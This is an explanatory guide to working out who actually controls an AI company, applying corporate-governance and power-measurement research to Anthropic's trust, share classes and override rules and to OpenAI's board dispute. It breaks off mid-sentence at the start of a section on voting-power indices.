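# How to find out who actually holds power inside an AI company

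## Formal authority and actual control

Under a company's rules, shareholders elect a board of directors, the board appoints a chief executive, and the chief executive runs the business. In practice, the person with the right to decide often goes along with somebody else. Formal authority is the right to decide that a law, charter, contract or class of shares gives to a person or body. Actual control is the ability to get one's way on important decisions when others with a stake in them want something else. A sole owner who runs their own shop has both, but in a large company the people with formal authority can have almost no actual control. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have spent about a century working out how to tell who has control. They mostly studied railroads, oil companies and city halls, but their methods also apply to AI companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT,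 and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### What shareholders, directors and executives may do

Shareholders own the company but have formal authority over few decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) lists the election of directors, fundamental changes such as a merger or a new charter, and decisions where directors have conflicts of interest. The board has authority over nearly everything else. Directors hire and dismiss the chief executive, set executive pay and approve the budget. They act by vote, so no director can give orders alone. They also owe the company fiduciary duties, meaning they must act with care and in its interest rather than their own. Executives decide whatever the board leaves to them, which is almost everything day to day, but the board can take back any of that authority.

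Shares come in classes, each with its own voting and economic rights. One class may carry ten votes a share, another none, and a third the right to fill particular board seats. Young technology companies rely heavily on share classes. According to Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025), venture capital firms, which buy stakes in startups, usually get preferred shares and board seats, and often a veto over certain large decisions. Together they frequently hold most of the votes, and through the board they can influence who runs the company and whether to sell it.

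To find out who holds formal authority, one has to read the company's governing documents. The certificate of incorporation, or charter, creates the company and defines its share classes. The bylaws set the rules for meetings, committees and officers. Separate voting, investor and trust agreements can also shift authority, for instance by obliging one shareholder to vote for another's nominee. Both Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are incorporated in Delaware, where anyone can order a copy of a company's charter from the state. Private companies can keep their bylaws and agreements confidential, and most do. A company that sells shares to the public must file its charter, bylaws and important contracts with the federal securities regulator, so Anthropic became much easier to study when it listed on the stock market in November 2026.

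Both Anthropic and OpenAI's business are public benefit corporations, a less common kind of for-profit company. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public purpose written into the charter. They do not have to put that purpose first, and the public cannot sue to enforce the duty. Delaware allows only shareholders to sue, and only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. This legal form does not determine who picks the directors.

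A nonprofit parent affects who picks a company's directors. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its own directors must pursue its charitable purpose, supervised by a state attorney general. If it has the right to appoint another company's board, it has formal authority over that company even with a modest share of the equity. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that the OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI's commercial company and can appoint and remove all of its directors. A purpose trust can hold similar authority. Ordinary trustees look after property for beneficiaries, who can sue them for neglect, while the trustees of a purpose trust hold property, such as a special class of shares, to advance an aim. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust that can elect and remove most of the company's directors.

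### Whose wish prevails

A right to decide is an instrument of power, and the political scientists Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, warned against mistaking such instruments for power itself. In their example, an armed sentry orders an approaching man to halt, and the man stops. If he stopped because he feared the gun, the sentry had power over him. But he may be a trained soldier who obeys sentries on principle. In that case the gun made no difference, and his stopping doesn't show whether the sentry could have stopped someone unwilling to obey.

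A board may have the right to dismiss the chief executive, but as long as the two agree, their dealings reveal little about which of them would win a dispute. Even a long record can mislead. If a board has approved every proposal its chief executive ever made, the directors may approve whatever arrives, or the chief executive may know what they would refuse and never propose it. The minutes would look the same in either case. Bachrach and Baratz discuss the second possibility under the name "anticipated reactions". A president who sends Congress only bills it already likes will see them all pass, but this does not mean the president has power over Congress.

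Bachrach and Baratz used the word "power" only for compliance under threat, and had separate terms for persuasion and reasoned agreement. That definition is too narrow for studying companies, where an executive may get her way simply by knowing more than the directors. But their requirement of a conflict is worth keeping, because control becomes visible when people want different things and one of them gives way.

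### Owners who do not control

The classic account of the gap between formal authority and actual control in companies is *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means. They argued that as the shares of large American companies spread over thousands of small holders, the owners were losing control of the companies. Means produced the book's statistics, as Bratton (2020) notes in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property Revisited*, and had already set out the underlying study in an article.

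*The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (Means, 1931) defines control as the actual power to select the board of directors or most of it, whether by commanding the votes or by pressuring those who do. Means allowed for exceptions, such as a bank that dictates policy to a company heavily in debt to it. Means then classified the 200 largest American railroads, utilities and industrial companies as they stood at the end of 1929.

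| Who had ultimate control | Share of companies | Share of their combined wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Management, with no dominant shareholder | 44% | 58% |
| Holders relying on a legal device | 21% | 22% |
| A minority shareholder or small group | 23% | 14% |
| A majority shareholder or small group | 5% | 2% |
| Owners of all or nearly all the stock | 6% | 4% |
| A receiver, after financial failure | 1% | negligible |

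Management kept control through proxy forms sent by post. At the Pennsylvania Railroad, the largest shareholder had 0.34% of the stock, and no director had even 0.1%. A small shareholder could ignore the annual election, travel to the meeting to cast a vote too small to matter, or sign a proxy form that gave the vote to a committee. Management chose the committee and the committee elected the directors, so the existing leadership in effect appointed its own successors, though no law gave it that right.

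The legal devices were cruder and are more familiar today. At the car maker Dodge Brothers, the preferred shares and four-fifths of the common shares had no vote for directors, so an investment bank controlled the $130 million company after putting less than $2.25 million into voting shares. Anthropic's founders, who kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters when the company listed, rely on a similar device. By Means's own test, however, the votes that matter are those that elect most of the board, and at Anthropic the trust holds those votes.

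Means's best evidence was a fight for control of Standard Oil of Indiana. John D. Rockefeller Jr. held 14.5% of the company and had dominated it unchallenged for years when he asked its chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign. Stewart refused, and at the next annual election of directors, in early 1929, he denied Rockefeller the use of the company's proxy machinery. The other directors backed Stewart, and the company declared a 50% stock dividend at a time that suited management. Days before the vote, both sides were claiming victory. Rockefeller won with 65% of the votes cast. Means thought the case probably marked the boundary between control by a minority owner and control by management, and he doubted that a less rich and less prominent man could have won with the same shares.

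He acknowledged that the figures were uncertain. He had reasonably reliable information for nearly two-thirds of the companies and relied on newspapers, inference and "street knowledge" for others. His dividing line between minority and management control, roughly 20% of the stock, was a judgment. He added that in many companies the managers themselves would have struggled to say who was in control. The percentages describe only 1929, but the practice of asking who can actually choose the board, rather than relying on the share register, has lasted.

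### Why the better-informed side decides

Means's test mostly covers who chooses the directors. Someone may choose every director and still decide very little if the directors approve whatever the executives propose. Aghion and Tirole built a model of when that happens, and their term "real authority" means roughly the same as actual control.

In a simple model, a board has formal authority and a management team makes proposals. They have at least three possible projects, which all look alike until somebody investigates. Some are so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. The board's favourite project is worth *B* to the board, and management's favourite is worth *b* to management. Because their interests partly overlap, management's favourite brings the board *αB* on average, and the board's favourite brings management *βb*, where *α* and *β* are above 0 and at most 1. Each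 side then puts effort into investigating. The board has probability *E* of learning what every project is worth, and management has probability *e*.

If the board has the information, it picks the project it prefers, whatever management recommends. If only management has it, management recommends the project it prefers and the board agrees, because a project worth *αB* on average is better than no project. If neither side has it, no project goes ahead. So management decides in practice with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, although the board could lawfully overrule it every time.

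If a part-time board has the information it needs on 20% of matters and the executives have it on 90%, the board gets its way on 20%. The executives get their way on the 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% where they are informed and the board is not. On the remaining 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%, nobody knows enough to act. These percentages are invented for illustration, but company boards normally do have part-time directors facing full-time executives.

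The board would have made the same choice on some of the matters in that 72%. In the simplest version of the model, only two projects are worth considering, and *α* is the chance that the board and the executives prefer the same one. If *α* is one half, then on 36% of all matters the executives get something an informed board would have turned down. The board's expected return, before counting the cost of its effort, is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*. Here that comes to 0.56*B*, a little over half of what the board would get if it always knew what it was approving.

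If the board doubled its coverage to 40% and nothing else changed, the executives' share would fall to 54%. But executives would also investigate less, because they do that work in the hope that their proposals will go through, and they gain less from it the more often the board overrules them. A weak board can therefore be a deliberate choice. Aghion and Tirole conclude that owners may sensibly leave supervisors overstretched to keep subordinates motivated.

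By the same algebra, executives under a board with formal authority gain from a better-informed board only if *β* is greater than *e*. In the example *e* is 0.9, so they do better to withhold helpful information unless the board's favourite option would give them more than nine-tenths of what their own would. Executives lose most by briefing the board when they are well informed and their aims differ from the board's.

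Urgency also weakens a board's oversight, because the board investigates less thoroughly when it has less time to decide. Aghion and Tirole note that an executive may have reason to present a plan late if the board would dislike it. Dividing the benefits of oversight among several owners can weaken it too, because each leaves the checking to the others.

A board with little expertise may hold more control than the model suggests if it consistently demands proof. Aghion and Tirole concede in a footnote that if management can produce verifiable evidence, a board that cannot identify the best project can still withhold approval until management rules out the harmful ones. The larger difficulty is that nobody outside the company observes *E* or *e*. As substitutes, Aghion and Tirole suggest using questionnaires, checking whom past decisions benefited, counting how often superiors overruled subordinates,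 and noting whom people inside the organisation court. They warn that the count misses every proposal that a subordinate dropped because it was sure to fail.

### Who sits, who stands out, who wins

Sociologists and political scientists had already argued over how to measure power, using American cities as test cases. In *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy*, Domhoff summarizes the rival indicators as who holds formal positions, who has a reputation for power, and who prevails when decisions are made.

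To find out who sits in positions of authority, a researcher lists the important offices and the people who hold them. The model for this approach is C. Wright Mills's *The Power Elite* (1956), which studied national power by tracing overlaps among the top positions in American business, politics and the military. The method uses public records, and anyone can repeat it. The researcher has to decide which offices count, and Scott (2012) admits in *Studying Power* that any such boundary is somewhat arbitrary. The political scientist Robert Dahl objected more basically that a researcher who studies only the people at the top will always find an elite there. An office gives its holder the means to prevail, but a list of offices doesn't show whether the holder ever uses them.

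For *Community Power Structure* (1953), Floyd Hunter asked well-placed people in Atlanta to name the city's leaders, had a panel of judges vote on the names, and treated the 40 with the most votes as the holders of power. This method can identify influential people who have no title, but it records beliefs about power, which depend on whom the researcher asks. Hunter's list included no Black Atlantans. This was partly because they were excluded from power, but Hunter suspected that his informants also could not or would not recognise the city's Black leaders, so he ran a separate study among Black residents. A survey of an AI company's researchers would risk the same problem, since its sales staff or investors might well name other people.

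Dahl preferred to study who won specific decisions. For *Who Governs?* (1961), he and his assistants used interviews, documents and direct observation to reconstruct decisions in New Haven on redevelopment, schools and nominations for office. They recorded who proposed what, who objected, and whose version survived. Dahl roughly measured a person's influence by how often they carried an important proposal against opposition, blocked someone else's, or started something that nobody opposed. Most participants had influence only in their own field, and only elected politicians played a central part in more than one. Of the three methods, this comes closest to measuring actual control as defined above, because the researcher looks for conflict and records the result. It also requires the most access. It misses decisions made behind closed doors, and Scott points out that it may also miss the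 important ones if the researcher has no independent way of telling which those are.

The best-known objection to Dahl concerns matters that never reach a decision. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Bachrach and Baratz argued that people also exercise power by sustaining values and procedures that keep awkward issues off the agenda. Dahl had studied a citizens' commission in New Haven that never vetoed the proposals of the mayor, Richard Lee, and he took this as a sign that it was nearly powerless. But Dahl also reported that Lee was very good at guessing what the commission would accept. Bachrach and Baratz replied that it was just as plausible that the commission was so strong that Lee never risked a proposal it would fight.

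*Decisions and Nondecisions* argues that researchers can study a decision nobody made because the suppressed grievance often leaves traces. In a small town that two sociologists had studied, school administrators had real complaints but kept quiet because they knew the town's leaders and its habit of unanimous votes. An interviewer could learn of those complaints, though no vote would reveal them. The equivalent in a company would be a safety concern that staff discussed but nobody took to the board. A researcher who expects hidden power can read any silence as proof of it, so this approach needs evidence that someone wanted the matter raised and a reason why they held back.

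Researchers still dispute how much the choice of method changes the answer. Domhoff, who sides with Hunter, reports that later studies of Atlanta using both reputations and decisions supported Hunter's findings, and that in Dallas all three methods identified the same people. Dahl's allies replied that Southern cities were special. Scott advises starting with positions and interpreting reputations and decisions in light of them. This suits companies well because the offices are the easiest part to establish, and a disputed decision is hard to understand without knowing who had the right to make it.

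### Why it matters at AI companies

AI companies try to reassure the public by pointing to who holds formal authority. OpenAI cites a nonprofit with a safety committee that can halt the release of a model, and Anthropic cites trustees without a financial stake. Stokel-Walker reports that under OpenAI's own framework the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee's power to halt a release matters only if its members learn enough in time to use it against him. Stokel-Walker could not find a clear answer in Anthropic's share prospectus about who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model.

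In November 2023 OpenAI's board exercised its formal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but within five days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Few disputes at AI companies become so public. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when the law requires so little disclosure.

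## Reading the documents: who appoints, who removes, who can change the rules

Formal authority is easier to identify than informal power because it is written down. Finding it still takes work, since companies often publish only favorable summaries of their governing documents. Anthropic is a good example because outsiders have studied its governing documents since 2023, disagreed about what they mean, and revised their views as new ones came out.

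### The procedure

1. Collect the company's governing documents and the founding papers of every trust, nonprofit or holding company that owns shares. Get the old versions too, and note when each one applied.
2. List the documents that exist but that the company withholds. The public ones often give them away, by borrowing a definition from them or mentioning a right set out in them.
3. For each body with any authority, ask who appoints its members, who can remove them, what it can veto, and who can amend or end its powers.
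4. Ask the same questions about whoever the answers name. Continue until the chain ends with particular people or returns to a body already on the list.
5. Turn every percentage into a number of people or votes. If a change needs 75% of a five-member board, it needs four directors.

The rules for amending the documents deserve the most attention. They may include an override clause, which lets some group, such as a supermajority of shareholders, change or end another body's powers. A trust that can replace most of a board is in a weak position if people who might object to its decisions can abolish it before it acts.

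Old versions matter because companies seldom announce small changes. One buyer paid Delaware $60 for a copy of Anthropic's 2025 certificate of incorporation. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) went through an online collection of earlier certificates and found that the company's legal purpose had changed. In 2021 it was to develop AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". In every later version up to 2024, the aim was "the long term benefit of humanity". Directors must weigh that purpose, so the wording has some legal effect, though both versions are broad enough to allow almost any decision.

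### The trust as Anthropic announced it

According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the company created a new class of share, Class T, for the trust alone to hold. The share carries the right to elect and remove some of the directors. That right covers one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by the lawyers who helped design the arrangement.

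Anthropic reasoned that directors tend to put shareholders' financial interests first because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company, but the general public cannot, and Anthropic expected AI to have unusually large effects on the public, both good and bad. Becoming a public benefit corporation allowed directors to consider those effects but did not make them accountable to anyone for whether they did. The trust was meant to provide that accountability by acting as a different kind of shareholder.

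Anthropic's board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him. The trust elects part of the board, and shareholders elect the rest, including one seat added for investors who joined in the company's 2023 funding round or later. Five trustees run the trust, serving one-year terms and electing their own successors.

Trustees choose their own successors, though Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. No outsider can vote a trustee out. This protects the trustees from pressure, but it also leaves nobody with an obvious duty to replace them if they neglect the job.

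The trust has few ways to block anything itself. The charter requires Anthropic to notify it before certain major steps, such as five calendar days before a sale or transfer of shares carrying half or more of the votes. If the trustees object, they have to act through the directors they elect. They also cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to elect directors willing to do it.

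The announcement was vague about who could change the trust. Anthropic expected most changes to come by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other shareholders. But it had also included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained seats, but the announcement gave no percentages. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted a way to correct mistakes, while making the arrangement hard to undo when the stakes were high.

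### Could shareholders override it?

In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the watchdog blog AI Lab Watch, observed that outsiders could not judge the failsafe without knowing how large the supermajority had to be and who held the voting shares. Anthropic had published neither, nor the trust agreement itself. The public facts were therefore consistent with a trust that would lose its powers as soon as it did something shareholders disliked.

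Stein-Perlman added that shareholders might never need to use the override, because the threat alone could restrain the trustees. Bachrach and Baratz described this problem of anticipated reactions.

Stein-Perlman also argues, less convincingly, that Anthropic's silence means the details must be embarrassing, since the company could easily disclose a few percentages. Private companies are normally silent about such details. Secrecy is a good reason not to give a safeguard credit, but it is weak evidence of what the hidden text contains.

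Disclosure is possible. The Oversight Board (2023), which reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms, publishes its trust papers, and they contain the kind of fact that was missing for Anthropic. Under one clause, the individual trustees may amend the board's founding agreement only with the consent of Meta and of the corporate trustee, a Delaware trust company. Meta can therefore veto any such amendment, but it cannot use that clause to amend the agreement alone.

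In June 2024 Stein-Perlman obtained Anthropic's certificate of incorporation from Delaware. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) quotes the thresholds for changing the provisions on the trust. Shareholders could meet these thresholds in either of two ways, and the trust's own shares did not count.

| Route | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate approval by each group | Majorities of the founders' voting shares, of the Series A preferred shares, and of the other voting preferred shares | 75% of the founders' voting shares, 50% of the Series A preferred, and 75% of the other voting preferred |
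| One count of all voting shares | 75% | 85% |

Series A was Anthropic's first large funding round. Separate approval gave the founders a veto. If seven founders held equal stakes, four of them could have approved a change for the group before November 2025, and six would have been needed afterwards. From that date, under the single count, any holders with more than 15% of the votes between them could block a change.

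The certificate also required approval from 75% of the directors, which Anthropic had not mentioned in its announcement. On a five-member board, that means four votes. Once the trust had elected three of the five, an amendment would need at least two directors the trust had chosen and could remove. Stein-Perlman thought this would protect the trust well against changes to the charter.

It might not protect the trust against its own founding agreement. According to its designers, that agreement also allowed the company, and groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough, to "enforce" the trust. Stein-Perlman feared this was a back door. An outside adviser later told him such a clause is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trustees break the rules. Stein-Perlman came to think the voting thresholds were probably reasonable, but he still could not work out who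 held which votes.

Readers of the charter disagreed about whether it allowed an override. Stein-Perlman wrote that one article seemed to let shareholders amend the trust's powers while another seemed to forbid it for as long as the Class T shares existed, and that he lacked the legal training to resolve this. A pseudonymous writer, loops (2026), examined a September 2026 version in *Anthropic's corporate structure* and found no way for other shareholders to overrule the trust. The Class T share could become an ordinary one only if the trust agreed. If loops was right, any override had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

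### What Anthropic's staff replied

After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, worried investors asked Anthropic whether the same thing could happen there. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*.

The charter does not show who owns the voting shares, but Israel also said, in remarks quoted in the discussion of Stein-Perlman's first post, that Amazon and Google, two of the largest investors, owned none. Neither did holders of the Series B shares, many of which the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had originally bought. None of them could elect directors or count towards a supermajority. This ruled out the simplest fear, that a technology giant would buy enough shares to abolish the trust, but did not show who had the votes.

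An Anthropic employee made a broader defence online, arguing that executives might influence the choice of directors, but only the trust had the right to fill its seats, and taking that right away would require extremely difficult amendments. The trustees also received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before its release. Critics accepted that the trust had formal authority but doubted that it was using it. One suggested that Israel's reassurance had weakened the trust, because an institution's power depends partly on whether people believe it will act.

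Both sides had a point, because they were answering different questions. The employee's evidence was about entitlement, and the critics' was about use.

### The board just before the listing

By early October 2026 the board had seven seats, and loops worked out who had elected each director. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Holders of voting preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had the right to fill the other four seats and had filled three of them, with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

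With one of its four seats unfilled, the trust had three directors on a board of six, rather than a majority of four out of seven. If its directors had voted against the other three, the chief executive would have broken the tie under the charter, unless he had a conflict of interest, as he presumably would in a vote on his own dismissal. On other matters, the trust could have lost a vote because of the empty seat.

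An earlier charter limited the trust more subtly. Certain decisions, listed in a confidential investors' agreement, needed the approval of either the preferred shareholders' director or 61% of the board. When the board had five seats, the trust's three directors made up 60% of it, so they could not have made those decisions by themselves. The rule was no longer in the charter by September 2026, but loops thought the confidential agreement probably still gave the investors' director some powers.

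The same writer inferred the existence of another hidden document from a definition in the charter. The charter gives "Founders" the meaning set out "in the Voting Agreement", which implies that such an agreement was already in force. Another passage suggests that the trust was a party to it, so the trust might have agreed to limit its freedom to choose directors. Nothing public showed that it had, but until someone could read the agreement, the statement that the trust elected four directors was only provisional.

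### Five classes of share

Anthropic had to disclose much more to list on the stock market. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that offers shares to the public, appeared on October 26. It describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
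| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC (a single share) | 50.1% of the total on general shareholder matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the majority of directors | No |

A registration statement is a draft that companies revise. *Anthropic IPO*, a consumer finance guide by Bercea, lists three amendments in November before the final prospectus of November 18, the day before trading began. Anyone citing the October text should check it against the final version, although the guide describes the same basic division of votes after the listing.

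The trust now elects the majority of the directors, known as the Class T directors. Shareholders elect the rest, but the founders' share carries 50.1% of the votes in those elections, so outside investors can no longer fill any seat without the founders' support. *Anthropic IPO Live*, from the financial news site Protos, quotes a warning in the prospectus that holders of Class A shares cannot swing an election or any other shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

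Large partners have even less say. Amazon's Class N shares amount to 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and carry no general vote. If Amazon sells them to an unrelated buyer, they generally become Class A shares, which do vote. These added votes would not reduce the founders' 50.1%, which stays the same however many other shares exist. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, citing a CNBC report on the prospectus, notes that the percentage also does not depend on how much of the company the founders own. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* cites a person close to the company who, before the listing, put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%.

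### How the founders decide, and what happens when they leave

Founder LLC is also a company, so the same questions apply to it. Its members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann is not a member, though he is often called a co-founder and has worked at Anthropic since January 2021.

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and the majority decides. If the founders split four to three, the share's entire 50.1% of the company's votes is cast as the four choose. The other three can still vote their own Class A shares, but each of their holdings carries only about 1.6% of the company's votes. Four founders who agree can therefore decide any ordinary shareholder vote, even if the chief executive is not one of them.

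A vote can't tie if all seven people take part, but it can once one of them leaves, so the company's rule for deadlocks becomes important then. That rule belongs in Founder LLC's own operating agreement, which should go on the list of documents to collect.

The founders' power does not last forever. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, the Class F share disappears after most of the co-founders have gone. The board then splits into three groups of similar size, with staggered three-year terms. Many companies once used this arrangement to resist hostile takeovers, because even a buyer with enough votes to win every election must wait years to replace the whole board. Most large American companies now elect all their directors every year.

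The trust would keep its majority throughout. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as they keep their share, and that the trust will run it once enough of them have left. The founders have some control over when that happens, since each can choose to stay.

Anthropic also planned for losing the trust. If the Class T share went away, or passed to someone who did not share the company's mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. That protection is much weaker, because no independent body could replace directors who failed to consider the public as required.

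### Who can override the trust now

Anthropic says on the cover of its prospectus that the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove the company's directors. Lawyers seldom write "generally" unless there are exceptions. Anthropic also uses the cover to introduce its employees' Class E shares, which earn no money and carry votes only on limited matters. A company has little reason to issue such shares unless it wants its employees' consent for something specific.

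Mowshowitz says that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This fits the share classes well and is the best available reading of who holds the override. But his one-line summary gives no percentages, so it does not establish how hard the override would be to use. An override that needs a bare majority of the employees who vote is much easier to use than one that needs 85% of all employees. The exact figure should come from the charter and the trust agreement, not from a commentary.

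It also matters which of those documents contains the clause. Under Delaware law, a board normally has to approve a charter change before shareholders can vote on it. The trust elects most of the board, so its directors could block an amendment by refusing to propose it, provided they stayed loyal to the trust. That protection disappears if the trust agreement lets founders and employees act directly, or if a clause already in the charter lets them act without an amendment.

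If Mowshowitz is right, people who work at the company now decide whether to override the trust. Under the 2024 charter, outside investors were essential to one route to an override and could contribute to the other. The founders' approval may also have become easier to get. Since November 2025, the route through separate groups had required 75% of the founders' voting shares, which is six of the seven founders if their stakes are equal. Founder LLC ordinarily acts on the votes of four, though it might have a stricter rule for overriding the trust, which also needs checking.

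Executives hire and dismiss Anthropic's employees, the board appoints the chief executive, and the trust elects most of the board. In principle, the trust sits above the people who can overrule it. In practice, the employees, who numbered about 5,300 at the end of September 2026, deal with executives every day and hardly ever with trustees. Many of them also own shares, so they would lose money if the trust made a decision that cut the company's value.

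The combination recalls OpenAI in November 2023, when staff and investors pressed the board to take back the chief executive it had dismissed. OpenAI's employees had no vote. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's founders and employees could use a lawful procedure to win a similar dispute, without threatening anybody.

### Protection from investors, or entrenched founders

Supporters of the design argue that it protects directors from investor pressure. Anthropic expects that safety will sometimes mean delaying or giving up profitable work, and shareholders who can replace the board could punish directors for it. The founders' share and the trust each prevent this. They also make an unwanted takeover much harder, which matters to a company worried about who might get hold of its technology.

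The design also spreads power more widely than its rivals' designs do. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, another Reuters report, contrasts it with SpaceX, which concentrated power in Elon Musk when it listed. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei has one of the seven votes on the founders' share and needs the votes of three other founders to win. The seven had stayed together for more than five years after leaving OpenAI, so they may be unusually good at settling disagreements, or they may agree so often that the majority requirement rarely restrains anyone.

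Most of the founders also work for the chief executive. Clark, Kaplan, Brown, McCandlish and Olah all have senior jobs at the company, and Daniela Amodei is its president and chairs its board. Seven people with separate careers and incomes would be a better check on him. The current arrangement mainly protects against one founder acting against the wishes of most of the others.

Critics see this as entrenchment because shareholders cannot remove the founders' influence however badly the company performs, and the founders keep it even if they sell most of their shares. Anthropic itself warned investors that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders might differ from theirs. This is clearly a disadvantage for buyers of ordinary shares. The effect on the public depends on whether the founders have better judgment than the investors, which no charter can guarantee.

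The possibility of an override is a separate objection that concerns safety more directly. The trust exists partly to act when the company's leaders are wrong. If those leaders can remove its powers with their employees' help, it is weakest in the dispute where it is most needed. The trustees might still prevail, but they would depend on persuading the other side. Founders could refuse to join an attack on the trust, employees could vote no, and an open fight would embarrass a company that advertises its trustees' independence.

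Stein-Perlman conceded in the original post that a trust nobody can correct would not be ideal either. Some override is reasonable because trustees might stop doing their job or abuse their position, and they choose their own successors. But giving that override to founders and employees is a problem because the trust is supposed to oversee the company they run. A court or an outside body could deal with failing trustees without the same interest in the outcome.

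Fortune (2026), reporting on a paper by the Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, counted only three companies that had ever given guardians of a mission power over investors. The arrangement had failed spectacularly at one and had already broken down once at another. The third company was Anthropic. The paper's title refers to Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that accused its parent company, Unilever, of dismissing its chief executive for supporting its political activism. Two bad outcomes in three are reason for caution, but three cases are too few to show that such guardians usually fail, and their powers differed in detail.

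### What a complete set of documents still leaves out

If Anthropic published the trust agreement, the voting agreement and the rules of Founder LLC, a reader could say exactly who may override the trust and by what majority. The reader would still not know whether the trustees were willing to use their powers.

The trust's record illustrates the difficulty. It was due to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce one until May 2024. It gained the right to elect three of five directors in November 2024, but Anthropic did not say until April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust formed a majority. A month later Kreps resigned, and his seat was still empty in October. Two of the five original trustees also left, Jason Matheny in December 2023 and Paul Christiano in April 2024, and the trust had not replaced either by the end of May 2024.

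These delays have several possible explanations, and reading the charter can't settle which is right, because its text would be the same in every case. Finding a good director for a company like Anthropic takes time, as one of its employees pointed out in reply to critics. The trustees may also have been content with the existing board, had too little time for the work, or waited for suggestions from the executives they were supposed to oversee.

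The documents also reveal little about the trustees' expertise. Anthropic describes the trust as having knowledge of AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Christiano was an AI safety researcher, but by mid-2026, according to a comment under Stein-Perlman's original post, the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who leads a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine, a foreign policy specialist, and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. That could matter under Aghion and Tirole's model, because trustees who cannot assess a technical risk themselves have to rely on people who can, and most of those people work for Anthropic.

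The rules of Founder LLC also wouldn't show how the seven founders, who are old colleagues, reach a decision. They may argue and then count votes, or most of them may defer to Dario Amodei. Either way, they would produce the same instruction on how to vote the Class F share, and an outsider would see only the result unless the founders kept minutes and released them.

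## Calculating voting power

A company's governing documents set each voter's share of the votes, which can be very different from their share of the power. Suppose three shareholders hold 49%, 49% and 2% of the votes, and a decision needs more than half. Any two of them can pass a decision together, but none can alone, so the holder of 2% has as much power as either of the others. If one large holder buys two percentage points from the other, the split becomes 51%, 47% and 2%. The buyer can now pass any decision alone, and the holder of 47% has no more voting power than someone with no shares.

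A voting power index measures how often a voter's choice changes the outcome. Anyone who knows how many votes each voter holds and the rule for passing a decision can calculate it.

### Swings and the two indices

A weighted voting game consists of a list of voters, the number of votes each one has (the weights) and the number of votes needed to pass a proposal (the quota). A coalition is any group of voters who support a proposal, and it wins if its votes reach the quota. A voter is a swing in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that voter.

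The lawyer John Banzhaf simply counted swings. In 1965 he showed that three of the six members of a county board in New York State had votes that could never affect a result. If *η*ᵢ is the number of coalitions in which voter *i* is a swing, the Banzhaf index is that voter's share of everybody's swings:

*β*ᵢ = *η*ᵢ ÷ (*η*₁ + *η*₂ + … + *η*ₙ)

Dividing *η*ᵢ by 2ⁿ⁻¹ instead, where *n* is the number of voters, gives the chance that voter *i* decides the outcome if everyone else votes by tossing a coin. This swing probability is often easier to interpret than the index.

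Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician, and Martin Shubik, an economist, had published a different index in 1954. They imagined voters joining a coalition one at a time, in random order. The voter whose arrival brings the total up to the quota is pivotal, and the Shapley–Shubik index is the proportion of all possible orders in which that happens to a given voter:

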